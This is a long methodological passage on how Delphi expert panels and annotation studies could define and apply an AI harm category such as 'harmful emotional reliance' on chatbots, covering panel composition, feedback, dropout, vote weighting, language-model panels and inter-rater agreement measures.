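|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 | 17 | 0 | 100% |
| 12 | 8 | 15.2 | 3 | 68% |
| 10 | 10 | 14 | 5 | 37% |
| 8 | 12 | 12.8 | 7 | 16% |
| 5 | 15 | 11 | 10 | 3% |

The last column accounts for chance in which engineers join, assuming the steering group draws them at random from a profession in which 40% support B. Chance matters most when the groups are about equal in size. Two panels, each with ten clinicians and ten engineers recruited in the same way, would reach opposite verdicts 46% of the time. They would then fail Dalkey's test that similar groups should reach similar results, even though both studies were run correctly.

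A larger panel reduces the effect of this kind of luck. With 50 clinicians, 50 engineers and the same 75% threshold, B would pass about 10% of the time instead of 37%. But a larger panel doesn't correct for an unbalanced mix of professions. One with 75 clinicians and 25 engineers would pass B every time.

Real panels are often small. Boulkedid, Abdoul and colleagues (2011), in *Using and Reporting the Delphi Method for Selecting Healthcare Quality Indicators*, reviewed 80 Delphi studies that chose measures of healthcare quality. The median study invited 17 people. Of the 69 studies that described their panel's specialties, 16 had only one specialty on the panel.

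Medical researchers have long worried about how a panel's composition affects its results. *A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments produced by formal consensus* (Hutchings and Raine, 2006) examined how the characteristics of participants, groups and procedures affect what panels decide. According to Schifano and Niederberger, mixed panels generally reach consensus on fewer questions than panels of similar people, and when groups differ in size, the result can favour the largest group's view. A steering group that wants to announce a consensus therefore has a reason to invite people who think alike. Schifano and Niederberger still treat a variety of professional knowledge as a mark of quality, and for a definition they are surely right. If engineers would read "lasting distress" differently from clinicians, it is better to find out during the study than after engineers have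 started labelling chat logs.

### Showing each group the other's votes

The panel's composition still matters after the first vote, because panellists see a summary of the results. On the panel of 15 clinicians and five engineers, everyone would read that 85% support B. The engineers couldn't tell from this figure that three of the five engineers had voted against it. *The COMET Handbook*, a guide to choosing which outcomes medical trials should measure, warns that such pooled feedback hides differences between groups.

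*Three nested randomized controlled trials of peer-only or multiple stakeholder group feedback* (Brookes, Macefield and colleagues, 2016) tested feedback that kept each group's scores separate. The trials were part of Delphi studies on colorectal cancer surgery, breast reconstruction and oesophageal cancer surgery. The first two studies were meant to select outcomes that every trial of the operation should measure, and the third to select information that every patient should receive beforehand. Patients and health professionals rated each item from 1 (not essential) to 9 (absolutely essential). Before the second round, the researchers randomly assigned them to see either their own group's scores or both groups' scores side by side. A group kept an item if at least 70% of its members rated it 7 or more and fewer than 15% rated it 3 or less.

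| Study | Scores shown | Items rated | Kept by both groups | Dropped by both | Groups split | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorectal | Own group | 46 | 10 | 20 | 16 | 65% |
| Colorectal | Both groups | 46 | 10 | 24 | 12 | 74% |
| Breast | Own group | 34 | 16 | 12 | 6 | 82% |
| Breast | Both groups | 34 | 17 | 15 | 2 | 94% |
| Oesophageal | Own group | 29 | 11 | 8 | 10 | 65% |
| Oesophageal | Both groups | 51 | 14 | 26 | 11 | 78% |

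In all three studies, patients and professionals agreed more when they could see each other's scores. In most groups, people changed about half of their ratings whichever feedback they received, so the feedback seems to have influenced how they changed their ratings rather than how many they changed.

Seeing the other group's scores mostly helped patients and professionals agree on what to leave out. In the table, all four additional agreements in the colorectal study and three of the four in the breast study were decisions to drop an item. For a harm definition, this effect would tend to narrow the category, unless the steering group also asked about exclusion and treated it as a finding.

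The oesophageal comparison is weaker than it looks because the participants did not all rate the same items. Those who saw only their own group's scores received only the items their group had kept in the first round, and patients and professionals had 29 of these in common. Those who saw both groups' scores rated 51 items, including many that one group had already rejected. Brookes and colleagues also made a fairer comparison, using average scores on the 29 common items. The gap between patients and professionals was 0.40 points among those who had seen only their own group's scores and 0.23 among those who had seen both.

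In the colorectal study, whether patients kept an item could depend on whose scores they saw. In the first round, patients rated passing blood 7 on average and professionals rated it 5. In the second round, 79% of the patients who had seen only other patients' scores called it essential, compared with 55% of those who had also seen the professionals' scores. With a 70% threshold, patients would have kept the item in the first case and dropped it in the second. But on another item, the number of lymph nodes that surgeons remove, patients moved away from the professionals, who had rated it higher than the patients had. The two arms had only 42 and 44 patients, so chance alone would push some items across the threshold, and the pattern across three trials is better evidence than any single item.

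Brookes and colleagues found only one earlier randomised study of this kind, by Campbell and colleagues in 1999. Physicians and health care managers rated measures of quality in primary care and saw either their own group's ratings or those of the whole panel. In that study, too, the choice of feedback affected which measures the panel considered valid.

A later trial did not confirm the effect. MacLennan, Kirkham and colleagues, in *A randomised trial comparing three Delphi feedback strategies*, asked patients and professionals to rate 79 outcomes of treatment for prostate cancer. One arm saw its own group's scores, another saw both groups' scores separately, and a third saw them combined. After the second round, patients and professionals agreed on 92%, 90% and 87% of the outcomes respectively. (The abstract gives 84% for the third arm, which was its figure before feedback.)

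Agreement had little room to improve, because it was already 91%, 90% and 84% in the first round. In the first arm, patients and professionals disagreed about only about seven of the 79 outcomes. Each arm also had only about 15 professionals. MacLennan and colleagues conclude that the form of feedback may not matter when the groups already agree, and that separate scores may help when they don't. Psychologists, engineers and chatbot users probably disagree more at first about "harmful emotional reliance" than surgeons and patients do about prostate cancer. The two cancer trials in which Brookes and colleagues found low initial agreement are therefore likely to be the better guide.

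### Why people change their votes

Patients and clinicians may use the same feedback differently. In *"Vicarious thinking" was a key driver of score change in Delphi surveys*, Fish, MacLennan and colleagues (2020) analysed 2,298 written reasons for changing a score, from Delphi studies on anal, gastric and prostate cancer. The prostate cancer study contained MacLennan's trial. The two most common reasons were having time to reflect and "vicarious thinking", or trying to see an outcome from someone else's point of view.

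| Share of reasons given | Anal cancer | Gastric cancer | Prostate cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicarious thinking, clinicians | 48% | 18% | 67% |
| Vicarious thinking, patients | 13% | 6% | 21% |
| Personal experience, clinicians | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Personal experience, patients | 28% | 20% | 22% |

Clinicians gave vicarious reasons about three times as often as patients in every study, though the 67% is only 12 of 18 reasons. People who said other panellists' scores had influenced them mentioned the patients' scores 103 times, the clinicians' scores 16 times and both 27 times. Otherwise, they didn't specify whose scores they meant. Fish and colleagues suggest that this could also explain why MacLennan's trial found no effect, since patients made up two thirds of the participants and most of them may not have used other people's scores.

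These explanations are self-reported, and many participants gave none. In the gastric study, only 29% of eligible participants explained even one change. People may not know why they changed a score, or may give a reason that sounds respectable. Still, a clinician has an obvious reason to ask patients what an illness is like, whereas a patient already knows what it has been like for them.

This is a reason for the chatbot panel to report each group's votes separately and to keep a record of each group's first vote. Clinicians can't learn from the users' votes if a pooled percentage hides them. Suppose a man who grieved for months after an update votes to include statement B, learns that most of the psychologists voted against it, and switches. He may have learned something from their reasons, or he may have assumed that they knew better. In the second case, the panel has lost the testimony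 it recruited him to give, and the final percentages would show only that agreement had risen.

### The make-up of two AI panels

The experts in the 2026 risk study by Saeri and colleagues were 68% male, and 79% came from Europe or North America. How a panellist judges the loss of family ties, for instance, may depend on how much people rely on their families where she lives. The panel's makeup doesn't prove that the results are wrong, but a larger panel recruited through the same networks would have had the same imbalances.

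Members of that panel also chose which areas they counted as experts in, so each risk had a different set of raters. Someone who has spent years studying a harm might know better how serious it is, or might have studied it because she already thought it was serious. The same problem would arise if panellists could choose which boundary cases to judge. People who consider emotional reliance important would volunteer to judge cases of it, and they would probably define it broadly.

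Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some of the experts may work for organisations with commercial or policy interests in AI. They argue that keeping responses anonymous and reporting only aggregate results limits the influence of any individual's interests. This argument holds when interests differ from person to person, but if a third of a panel works for chatbot companies, any bias they share will remain in the average.

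The second panel, described in Reinke, Li and colleagues (2025), *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development*, consisted of 92 experts who listed the mistakes researchers make when they test AI systems that analyse surgical videos. Of these experts, 75% had a technical background, 30% a clinical one and 5% both. The percentages total 100 if the 5% are also counted in each of the other two groups, which would leave 70% with only a technical background. Seventy percent of the panel were affiliated with institutions in Europe, 25% in North America, 7% in Asia and 2% in Africa.

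A technical majority makes sense for many of the panel's questions, such as how to calculate a confidence interval from video frames, but less sense for the question of whether a performance measure reflects what surgeons need. The panel kept only recommendations that more than 80% of voters supported. If voters had the same mix of backgrounds as the panel, a recommendation could reach 82% with support from all the purely technical voters and only two fifths of the others.

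Turnout in the six Delphi rounds was 64%, 70%, 48%, 53%, 46% and 60%. The panel agreed on the final list of mistakes in the fourth round, with 98% of respondents in favour, so about 52% of the whole panel expressed support. Those who didn't respond may have had no objection or no time, and Reinke and colleagues warn that uneven participation could have biased the selection. Overall turnout can't show whether surgeons missed more rounds than engineers, so a study with several professions should report turnout for each.

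### Who accepts, and who stays

Recruitment can bias a panel before anyone votes. In the review by Boulkedid and colleagues, 63 studies reported how they chose their experts. Of these, 27 used renown, 22 used membership of an organisation, 10 used recommendations and only eight used years of experience. A researcher well known for her work on chatbot dependence is likely to believe that chatbot dependence exists. If she recommends colleagues, they will probably share her view. This is one reason Schifano and Niederberger advise against "snowballing", where experts suggest others for the panel.

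Willingness to take part can have a similar effect. Suppose the steering group invites 200 experts who are evenly divided on statement A, about the user who drops friends and family. An expert who thinks the user's choice is nobody else's business has little reason to spend several evenings defining it. If 60% of the supporters accept but only 30% of the opponents do, the panel starts with 60 supporters and 30 opponents. If 90% of those supporters and 70% of those opponents stay to the end, 54 supporters and 21 opponents remain. Support has risen from 50% to 72%, enough to meet a 70% threshold, without anyone changing their mind.

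These rates are invented, but low acceptance is common. In the colorectal study, only 36% of the invited patients and 31% of the invited professionals completed the first questionnaire. Research by Rowe, Wright and McColl, cited by Brookes and colleagues, also suggests that dissenters are more likely to drop out.

MacLennan and colleagues compared the first-round scores of people who left the panel with those of people who stayed. The averages were 6.0 and 5.8, which suggests that neither group generally scored much higher than the other. But an average over 79 outcomes could hide strong disagreement about a few of them. For a definition, the steering group should compare the scores separately for each disputed case.

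Dropout can also change the balance between groups. In the anal cancer study analysed by Fish and colleagues, 26% of patients left between rounds, compared with 15% of clinicians. Patients therefore fell from 40% of the panel to 37%. This shift is small but would be enough to reverse a close result.

The people who have suffered most can be the hardest to keep on a panel. Of the 185 oesophageal patients who completed the first round, 11 had died and eight were too ill to take part by the second. A study of emotional reliance might lose the users who are in the deepest distress, or who can't bear to think about the chatbot they lost. If only those who have recovered remain, the panel may underestimate how long the distress lasts. Interviews or a single short questionnaire would demand less of people in distress than three or four rounds.

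Published response rates can conceal much of a panel's dropout. *Who Are You*, a Delphi study of a school curriculum, cites 70% as the commonly recommended minimum participation rate. Of the 294 experts who accepted its invitation, 214 answered the first round and 173 answered the third. The study therefore kept 81% of those who started but 59% of those who accepted, and whether it meets the 70% minimum depends on which group is counted. Boulkedid and colleagues found that only 31 of the 80 studies they reviewed reported response rates for every round.

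Before listing names, a steering group can decide which professions, regions and points of view the panel needs. It can also send two or three statements to everyone who declines to join and ask them to vote on those. Even a few dozen answers would show whether the people who declined think differently from the panel.

### Who is an expert on a harm?

Someone who has been harmed by a chatbot may know things about the harm that no clinician or engineer does. Yet panels have often left out the people affected by the topic under study. In Boulkedid and colleagues' review, 40 studies included more than one kind of participant. Of these, 38 had health professionals and only eight had patients. In Schifano and Niederberger's review of more recent studies, about a quarter of the panels included patients or other affected people.

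Panellists sometimes notice that groups are missing from their panel. For *Providing culturally appropriate mental health first aid*, Aboriginal experts helped write guidelines on supporting Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander adolescents. When asked how to improve future studies, they suggested including people who use mental health services, parents and elders.

Affected people can supply missing cases and correct professionals' assumptions about them. For *The doing, being, becoming, and belonging (DB3) scale* (Hitch and Pepin, 2026), occupational therapy academics and members of the public reviewed a questionnaire about how satisfied people are with their everyday activities. Some of the academics doubted that the public would understand it. "Most people are really going to struggle with this concept," one wrote. But every member of the public who rated the items found all of them understandable.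 The survey asked only whether each item was clear, so they could still have understood an item differently from how it was intended.

The way the steering group recruits affected people can settle part of what the panel is supposed to decide. Medicine has this problem less often, because a hospital can identify cancer patients without asking whether they think cancer is bad for them. If the steering group advertises for "people harmed by emotional reliance on a chatbot", it will get people who have already decided that their experience was a harm. It will miss the contented user in statement A, who sees nothing wrong with having dropped his friends, and the heavy user in statement C.

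A better notice would ask for people who use a chatbot for company every day, or used to, whether or not they regret it. The steering group could then recruit users of both kinds. It should probably recruit relatives too, because a daughter whose father no longer answers her calls has also lost something, and her father may not be the best judge of that loss.

Experience of one case doesn't make someone an authority on all of them. A woman who recovered from her grief in a month may find it hard to believe that someone else is still grieving after a year. A psychologist who has treated 30 such people knows more about the range, but she has met only those who sought treatment. Engineers may know best whether a company could have warned its users before changing the chatbot. None of this knowledge settles whether it should count as a harm when someone withdraws from their family and is content.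 That is partly a question of values, on which a psychologist has no more authority than a user, even if she has better evidence about what tends to happen next.

### Pool, weight or separate

Once the panel contains several groups, the steering group must decide how to combine their votes. Pooling gives every panellist one vote, so the result depends on how many people from each group happened to join. In the first example, support for B is 85% with 15 clinicians and 5 engineers, and 70% with 10 of each.

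Weighting the groups equally removes this dependence. Support is (100% + 40%)/2 = 70% on both panels, apart from luck. But someone still has to decide what counts as a group. If the steering group treats psychologists and psychiatrists as separate professions, support becomes (100% + 100% + 40%)/3 = 80%, and B passes a 75% threshold. *The COMET Handbook* mentions weighting as a possibility but notes that there is no guidance on what the weights should be. Weighting also gives each member of a small group a lot of influence. With two groups and only five engineers, one engineer changing her mind moves the result by ten percentage points.

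The third option is to require agreement within each group. B would then fail on both panels because most engineers reject it. The steering group could report that clinicians and engineers disagree, which would be more informative than reporting either 70% or 85%.

The DB3 study has separate results for academics and the public. Hitch and Pepin asked both groups whether each of the questionnaire's 42 items was relevant, and used a different critical value of Lawshe's ratio for each group because the groups differed in size. The table lists the two items with the least support among the academics and the three with the least support among the public.

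| Item | Academics who called it relevant | Members of the public | Both groups pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources to do things | 24 of 43 (56%) | 19 of 19 (100%) | 43 of 62 (69%) |
| Opportunities to do things | 26 of 43 (60%) | 18 of 19 (95%) | 44 of 62 (71%) |
| Meeting spiritual needs | 35 of 42 (83%) | 12 of 17 (71%) | 47 of 59 (80%) |
| Meeting cultural needs | 36 of 42 (86%) | 12 of 17 (71%) | 48 of 59 (81%) |
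| Belonging with people of a similar background | 36 of 41 (88%) | 12 of 17 (71%) | 48 of 58 (83%) |

All five items would pass Lawshe's test if the votes were pooled. When each group's votes are counted separately, the first two items fail among the academics. Hitch and Pepin report that every item passed among the public, but this appears to be a mistake. By the exact test that Ayre and Scally use, an item needs 13 votes from a group of 17, so the last three items fall one vote short.

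When the two groups disagreed about resources, they may have been answering different questions. Some academics thought that money and tools were relevant to what people do but belonged to a separate concept. The members of the public may only have meant that money matters in their lives. Hitch and Pepin kept these items and scored them on a separate scale. On a harm panel, a similar split could mean that one group is voting on whether a case falls in the category and the other on whether it is serious.

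The public's lower ratings for culture and spirituality call for more caution. Of the 19 members of the public, 18 were women, 18 were born in Australia, and all spoke English as their main language. Dividing a panel into academics and the public doesn't make either group representative, and people from minority cultures might have rated the same items quite differently.

Testing each group separately also gives small groups more power, because Lawshe's test requires a group of five to be unanimous. If the chatbot panel had 40 clinicians and five users, a single user could block any statement. Schifano and Niederberger cite advice from Beiderbeck and colleagues to analyse groups separately if each has 15 to 20 members. A panel of clinicians, engineers and users would then need at least 45 people, plus extra recruits to allow for dropout.

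With groups of that size, the most defensible rule would be to call a case "covered" or "not covered" only if every group separately reaches that verdict, and to call it "disputed" otherwise. This rule will leave more cases unresolved than pooling the groups would. Whoever maintains the taxonomy may still have to include or exclude the disputed cases, but can do so openly, knowing which groups objected.

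### Panels of language models

Some researchers have proposed putting language models on the panel, which would avoid having to recruit and keep people. Khan and Prithula, in *(Ψ) PSI-DELPHI*, describe a Delphi study in which all the panellists are models, and their example used Gemini 3 Pro, ChatGPT 5.2 and DeepSeek v3. The models scored, from 5 to 10, how strongly regulators of AI in education should protect six things, including people, data and institutions. Each model gave reasons, received the others' anonymised scores and reasons, and could revise its scores. The procedure continues until statistical measures show close agreement, and the average becomes the final score.

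Before scoring anything, each model has to restate the task and define its main terms in its own words. The organisers exclude any model that widens, narrows or reinterprets a definition, without correcting it or letting it try again. Human panels could usefully borrow the restatement step. A steering group that asked every expert to explain what "lasting distress" means before voting would catch many misunderstandings. But it shouldn't exclude the experts who got it wrong, because when the definition is what's being studied, a careful reader who misunderstands it has found a fault in the wording.

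Agreement among models is also weaker evidence than agreement among people. Lawshe's test assumes that panellists vote independently, but language models learn from overlapping collections of text, so three of them may agree because they were trained on the same opinions. Adding more models, or running one model 20 times under different professional titles, would increase the number of votes more than the amount of evidence. The panel's composition also remains a problem, because someone still has to choose the models and write the instructions.

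A model also can't give a first-hand account of being affected when a company changes its chatbot, though it can repeat what users have written about the experience. Those users had no say in how the model would represent them, and people who never wrote about their distress may be missing from its answers.

Khan and Prithula recommend the method for early exploration, for testing how sensitive a result is to its assumptions, and for comparisons too large for a human panel. They do not propose using it to replace human experts or to settle real disagreements. They also mention a hybrid proposal by Calleo and colleagues, in which models support a human panel.

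The surgical study used AI in a more limited way. Its organisers asked research tools from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity to look for mistakes the panel had missed, and the human experts then checked the suggestions. Models could similarly propose boundary cases for a harm definition or find ambiguous sentences in it. The panel can judge a suggested case on its merits, whatever its source, but the value of a vote depends on what the voter knows and whom the voter can speak for.

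## Does an agreed definition make people classify cases the same way?

Experts who vote for the same definition may have different cases in mind. If 15 panellists accept "emotional dependence on a chatbot that harms the user", some may count losing touch with friends as harm, while others count only distress. They may not notice the difference until they have to classify a particular user.

A short definition can do little to make people classify cases the same way. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 60 people into three groups, which all labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Average agreement was 74% in the group that went by personal feeling, 73% in the group given a short definition of hate speech, and 94% in the group given detailed guidelines. The first two groups didn't differ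 systematically in which posts they disagreed about, so the people with the short definition were probably still applying their own views.

A vague definition may be easier to approve. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, note that lawmakers can be more willing to pass an ambiguous law because each can read a preferred meaning into it. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, found no sign that vaguer statements attracted broader support from opposing groups in public discussions of ride-hailing and climate policy. However, their ambiguity scores came from readers simulated by a language model, and in a separate test such scores correlated only moderately with those of real people (0.48). A panel that wants to finish its work may also behave differently from the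 public.

Dong and colleagues measure a text's ambiguity by how much many readers disagree when they apply it to concrete cases. When they instead asked a language model to rate how ambiguous each text was, its ratings did not predict well where people disagreed. Experts may judge wording better than a model does, but it is safer to have them classify cases before they adopt a definition, as American psychiatrists did in the field trials for their diagnostic manual, the DSM-5.

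### Percentage agreement and kappa

The simplest measure of such a trial is percentage agreement, the share of cases that two people classify the same way. For example, two psychologists might read 100 chat logs and decide whether each user shows "harmful emotional reliance on a chatbot".

| | Second psychologist: covered | Second psychologist: not covered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First psychologist: covered | 20 | 5 | 25 |
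| First psychologist: not covered | 10 | 65 | 75 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 20 + 65 = 85 logs, or 85%. But they would agree on many logs even if they classified them at random, because both usually answer "not covered". Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The first psychologist includes 25% of the logs and the second 30%. By chance, they would both include 0.25 × 0.30 = 7.5% and both exclude 0.75 × 0.70 = 52.5%, so chance agreement is 60%. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60), or about 0.63. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. By a common convention, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate" and those from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial".

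Kappa matters most when a harm is rare. Suppose both psychologists include one log, the first alone includes five more, the second alone includes ten more, and both exclude the remaining 84. They still agree on 85% of the logs, but they agree on only one of the 16 users whom at least one of them considers harmed. Chance agreement is now 84.3%, so kappa falls to 0.04.

Röttger and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for larger groups. It was 0.20 for the group that relied on personal feeling, 0.15 for the group given the short definition and 0.78 for the group given the detailed guidelines. The 73% agreement in the short-definition group was therefore only slightly better than chance.

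### Six sources of definitions

*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) is the most detailed study of this problem for AI harm categories. It compares six sources of definitions for harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime. Four are published taxonomies: OpenAI's moderation categories, Meta's Llama Guard 3, MLCommons' AILuminate and NVIDIA's AEGIS. The other two are Cisco's own one-paragraph definitions and its much longer rule documents, which the paper calls constitutions. Berlin and Swanda both work for Cisco AI Defense, which develops systems that detect harmful content in conversations with AI.

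A single model, GPT-5.4, applied every definition to 392 conversations from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. Berlin and Swanda compared the resulting labels with one another and with human annotators' labels. For non-violent crime, the labels from pairs of sources differed on between 209 and 587 of every 1,000 conversations. For hate speech, they differed on only 3 to 20 of every 1,000.

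Non-violent crime is a broad category, and short definitions of it cover different things. Llama Guard 3's definition lists fraud, theft, drug crimes and hacking, among others, but not piracy. The passages that Berlin and Swanda took from AEGIS include encouraging people to use alcohol or tobacco. Labels based on Cisco's own paragraph also differed greatly from those based on the long document it summarises.

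Berlin and Swanda attribute the low figure for hate speech to its "tight boundaries", since most definitions require an attack on a protected characteristic such as race or religion. I doubt this is the whole explanation, because HarmBench has no hate speech category and there may have been few cases to disagree about. In *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) had three models label the same texts under competing definitions of six concepts. Hate speech again had the lowest disagreement, at 2.9% to 5.0%, but no model labelled more than 3.3% of the texts as hate speech under any definition. Claude Sonnet 5 labelled about 20 of 600 texts as hateful under one definition and about four under another, which is a large difference for anyone counting hate speech, even though most labels stayed the same.

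*xList-Hate* (2026) describes substantial differences in scope and threshold between legal, institutional and scholarly definitions of hate speech. In *To Jev or Not?* (2026), giving models a dataset's own definition of hate speech changed between 2.8% and 27.9% of their classifications. One model changed its answer on 19.1% of the texts in a dataset, but its overall accuracy score moved by only 0.7 points because the corrections and new mistakes nearly cancelled out.

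### Three people and three models

Cisco's document on harassment is more than 300 lines long. It classifies a conversation as harassment only if there is a real target, hostile personal intent and targeting behaviour, which a reader checks in that order. The document also defines key terms, separates harassment from neighbouring categories, works through examples and records rulings on difficult cases. Each conversation gets one label for whether someone tried to cause or obtain harm (intent) and another for whether harmful material appeared (content). For example, a user who asks for a defamatory message and is refused has shown intent, but the conversation contains no harmful content.

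Four annotators labelled the HarmBench conversations using the full documents. Berlin and Swanda compared three of these annotators with three models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1), which had the same documents. The table shows how many conversations per 1,000 lacked a unanimous label for intent.

| Category | Three people | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
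| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

Berlin and Swanda conclude that annotators can't keep such long documents in mind and fall back on intuition. They examined the 91 cases in which most annotators disagreed with most models. The annotators often placed a conversation in a neighbouring category without asking whether it also belonged in this one. They also flagged death threats without an identifiable target, which the rules exclude.

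Disagreement about piracy may account for most of the difference on non-violent crime. A rate of 301 per 1,000 means the three people were divided on 118 of the 392 conversations. Berlin and Swanda report that only one of the four annotators flagged the request "How can I download a copyrighted movie for free?", and that there were 100 similar cases. If that annotator was among the three in the comparison and the votes on the similar cases were the same, piracy would explain about 100 of the 118 divided votes. The document states that piracy is covered, so a reminder of that rule might have removed most of the difference.

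Röttger and colleagues' results also suggest that people can follow detailed guidelines, at least for one category at a time. Cisco's annotators had to distinguish between several categories. Berlin and Swanda acknowledge that better training would probably prevent some of the mistakes, but they consider it too expensive to retrain annotators whenever the rules change.

### Turning disagreements into rules

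Berlin and Swanda use disagreement between models to improve their documents. When models from different companies classify a conversation differently, an AI tool looks for the passage responsible and drafts a change. A person accepts, edits or rejects the draft. The models then reclassify the same test cases to check that the change worked and caused no new problems. One change established that a threat quoted in a news report is not harmful content.

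They tested the finished documents on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. With one-paragraph definitions, Claude Opus 4.6 and five other models disagreed on 2 to 66 conversations per 1,000, depending on the model, category and type of label. With the long documents, the rate was below 3 per 1,000 for the stronger models. The largest reduction was 57-fold, from 22.9 to 0.4, for GPT-5.4 Mini on intent to harass.

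These rates look less impressive given how rare harassment is. It made up only 0.88% of the traffic Berlin and Swanda used to calculate their weights, so one disagreement per 1,000 conversations is about one for every nine cases of harassment. The documents may also reduce disagreement partly by making the categories narrower, since a rule that excluded every conversation would produce no disagreement. Under the harassment document, readers should flag a conversation only when every required element is unambiguously present.

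Even the long documents left 191 disagreements among the three strongest models. In most of those that Berlin and Swanda checked by hand, each model had relied on a different passage of the same document. For example, a rule about slurs might conflict with an exception for education. The models also often disagreed about how suspicious to be of the user. The documents set a general level of caution, such as "high", but the models interpreted it differently.

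### Is a consistent label a correct one?

The harassment document shows why consistency is not enough. Its first version excluded political criticism of public figures, and the model using it missed 26 (65%) of the HarmBench conversations that the human labels counted as harassment. Of these, 17 were requests to invent defamatory material about named politicians. The four annotators had unanimously labeled 23 of the 26 as harassment, so they disagreed with where the document drew the line.

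By version 1.5, the share of missed cases had fallen to 48%, and the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, had risen from 0.47 to 0.65. The models could agree closely even though the document still left out nearly half of what the annotators considered harassment. Some annotators may have misapplied the rules. Berlin and Swanda treated the annotators' rejection of the piracy rule as a mistake, but treated their unanimous view of defamation as evidence of a problem with the document. Either judgment may be right, but more consistent labels can't show whether it is.

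The people who make these rulings work for a company with an interest in where the boundary lies. Berlin and Swanda write that customers switch off a system if it blocks too many legitimate conversations. That is a sensible reason for a product to have a narrow category, but a public taxonomy might need a broader one. Cisco has not published the documents, because they describe harmful behaviour in detail, so outside experts can't examine the rulings.

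Models may also share an interpretation that experts would reject. He et al. used five models to judge whether responses complied with 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one model's judgment differed from the others' in more than half of the scenarios. Yet all five tended to interpret the rules broadly. If experts intended "harmful emotional reliance" to cover only severe cases, several models might all include milder ones, and comparing their labels would not reveal the mistake.

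### Narrowing the question

Experts can also agree more easily when they have fewer factors to consider. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of medical advice from AI, for which physicians rated 4,249 possible actions in 100 cases based on real consultations. Three physicians independently rated each action on a nine-point scale from clearly inappropriate to clearly appropriate. They were to consider only medical harm to the patient, not costs or effects on the health system. Their ratings were concordant for 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions.

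"Concordant" means that all three ratings fell within a three-point range. Three physicians rating at random across the whole scale would achieve this about 19% of the time, so 95.5% is strong evidence that the physicians agreed on which actions were good or bad, but weaker evidence that they agreed on how bad. A 7 means that leaving out the action could do mild harm and a 9 that it could do severe harm, but ratings of 7, 8 and 9 still count as concordant, although Wu and colleagues required unanimity before they counted a harm as severe. The 95.5% also leaves out actions in the uncertain middle of the scale, which most resemble boundary cases.

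The study had no comparison group that judged harm more broadly, so it can't show how much the narrow question helped. The physicians also shared medical training and had a specific patient to consider. A panel on chatbot harms could copy the approach by considering only harm to the user. This would prevent arguments about harm to relatives, but the category would exclude cases such as a user who stops answering his daughter's calls, where the daughter is harmed.

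### Models that classify incidents

The MIT incident tracker uses a language model to classify reports, and its makers have compared several models with people. For the *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers independently classified ten incidents under five schemes, including severity of harm and the risk levels in the EU's AI Act. MIT measured agreement on those two schemes with a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. The reviewers reached 0.56 on the EU risk levels but only 0.31 on severity, even though they worked from the same written criteria.

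The reviewers then discussed their differences and settled on a consensus label for each rating. MIT tested eight models against these labels. On severity, several models agreed with the consensus at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other. On the EU risk levels, four of the eight agreed with the consensus less than chance would predict. After MIT added five clarifications to the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human level of agreement on all five schemes.

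MIT calls this a pilot. It tested the clarifications on only ten incidents and warns that changing one classification moves the share of exact matches by ten percentage points in schemes with one rating per incident. It also developed the clarifications on those same ten incidents, and plans to check them on others.

The human level is also easier to reach than it sounds, because MIT compared the models with the consensus but compared the reviewers with each other. Suppose two reviewers initially agree on six of ten incidents, then settle the other four by each accepting the other's answer on two. Each reviewer's original answers match the consensus on eight incidents. A model that matches the consensus on six would reach the "human level" despite doing worse than either reviewer.

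*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for labels describing how organisations responded to AI incidents. On a measure of overlap from 0 to 1, two human annotators scored 0.66 with each other, while the model scored 0.76 with one and 0.81 with the other. The paper concludes that the model's labels fall within normal human variation and are good enough for analysing thousands of records. That is reasonable for broad trends, but the result doesn't show what a disputed category should cover, because a model can agree with two people more than they agree with each other if its labels fall between theirs.

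### Trying a definition on cases

A panel can run its own trial before adopting a definition. For "harmful emotional reliance", the steering group might write 40 short cases: ten that clearly belong, ten that clearly don't and 20 boundary cases, including variations on statements A, B and C. It should report the results for clear and boundary cases separately, because a set of mostly difficult cases will make any definition look worse than it does in ordinary use.

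The panellists should classify the cases without seeing one another's answers. For each case, they should say whether the wording covers the user and whether the category should cover him. Röttger and colleagues similarly distinguish between asking annotators to apply a given rule and asking for their own beliefs. If Cisco's annotators had answered both questions about piracy, Berlin and Swanda could have seen whether the annotators had overlooked the rule or rejected it. The panellists should also name the words on which they based their answers.

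Suppose the revised definition covers a user who "drops friends and family", and one case describes a student who has cancelled on her friends three times to talk to a chatbot. Eight panellists say the wording covers her and seven say it doesn't, but all 15 think the category should include only people who have stopped seeing their friends. They disagree about what "drops" means, so the steering group can fix this by clarifying the wording.

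The next case is a contented man who has stopped seeing his friends. Everyone agrees that the wording covers him, but six panellists think it shouldn't. Their disagreement is about values, so more precise wording would make it clearer without resolving it. The panel can discuss the case and vote again, or the taxonomy can include more than one label for it.

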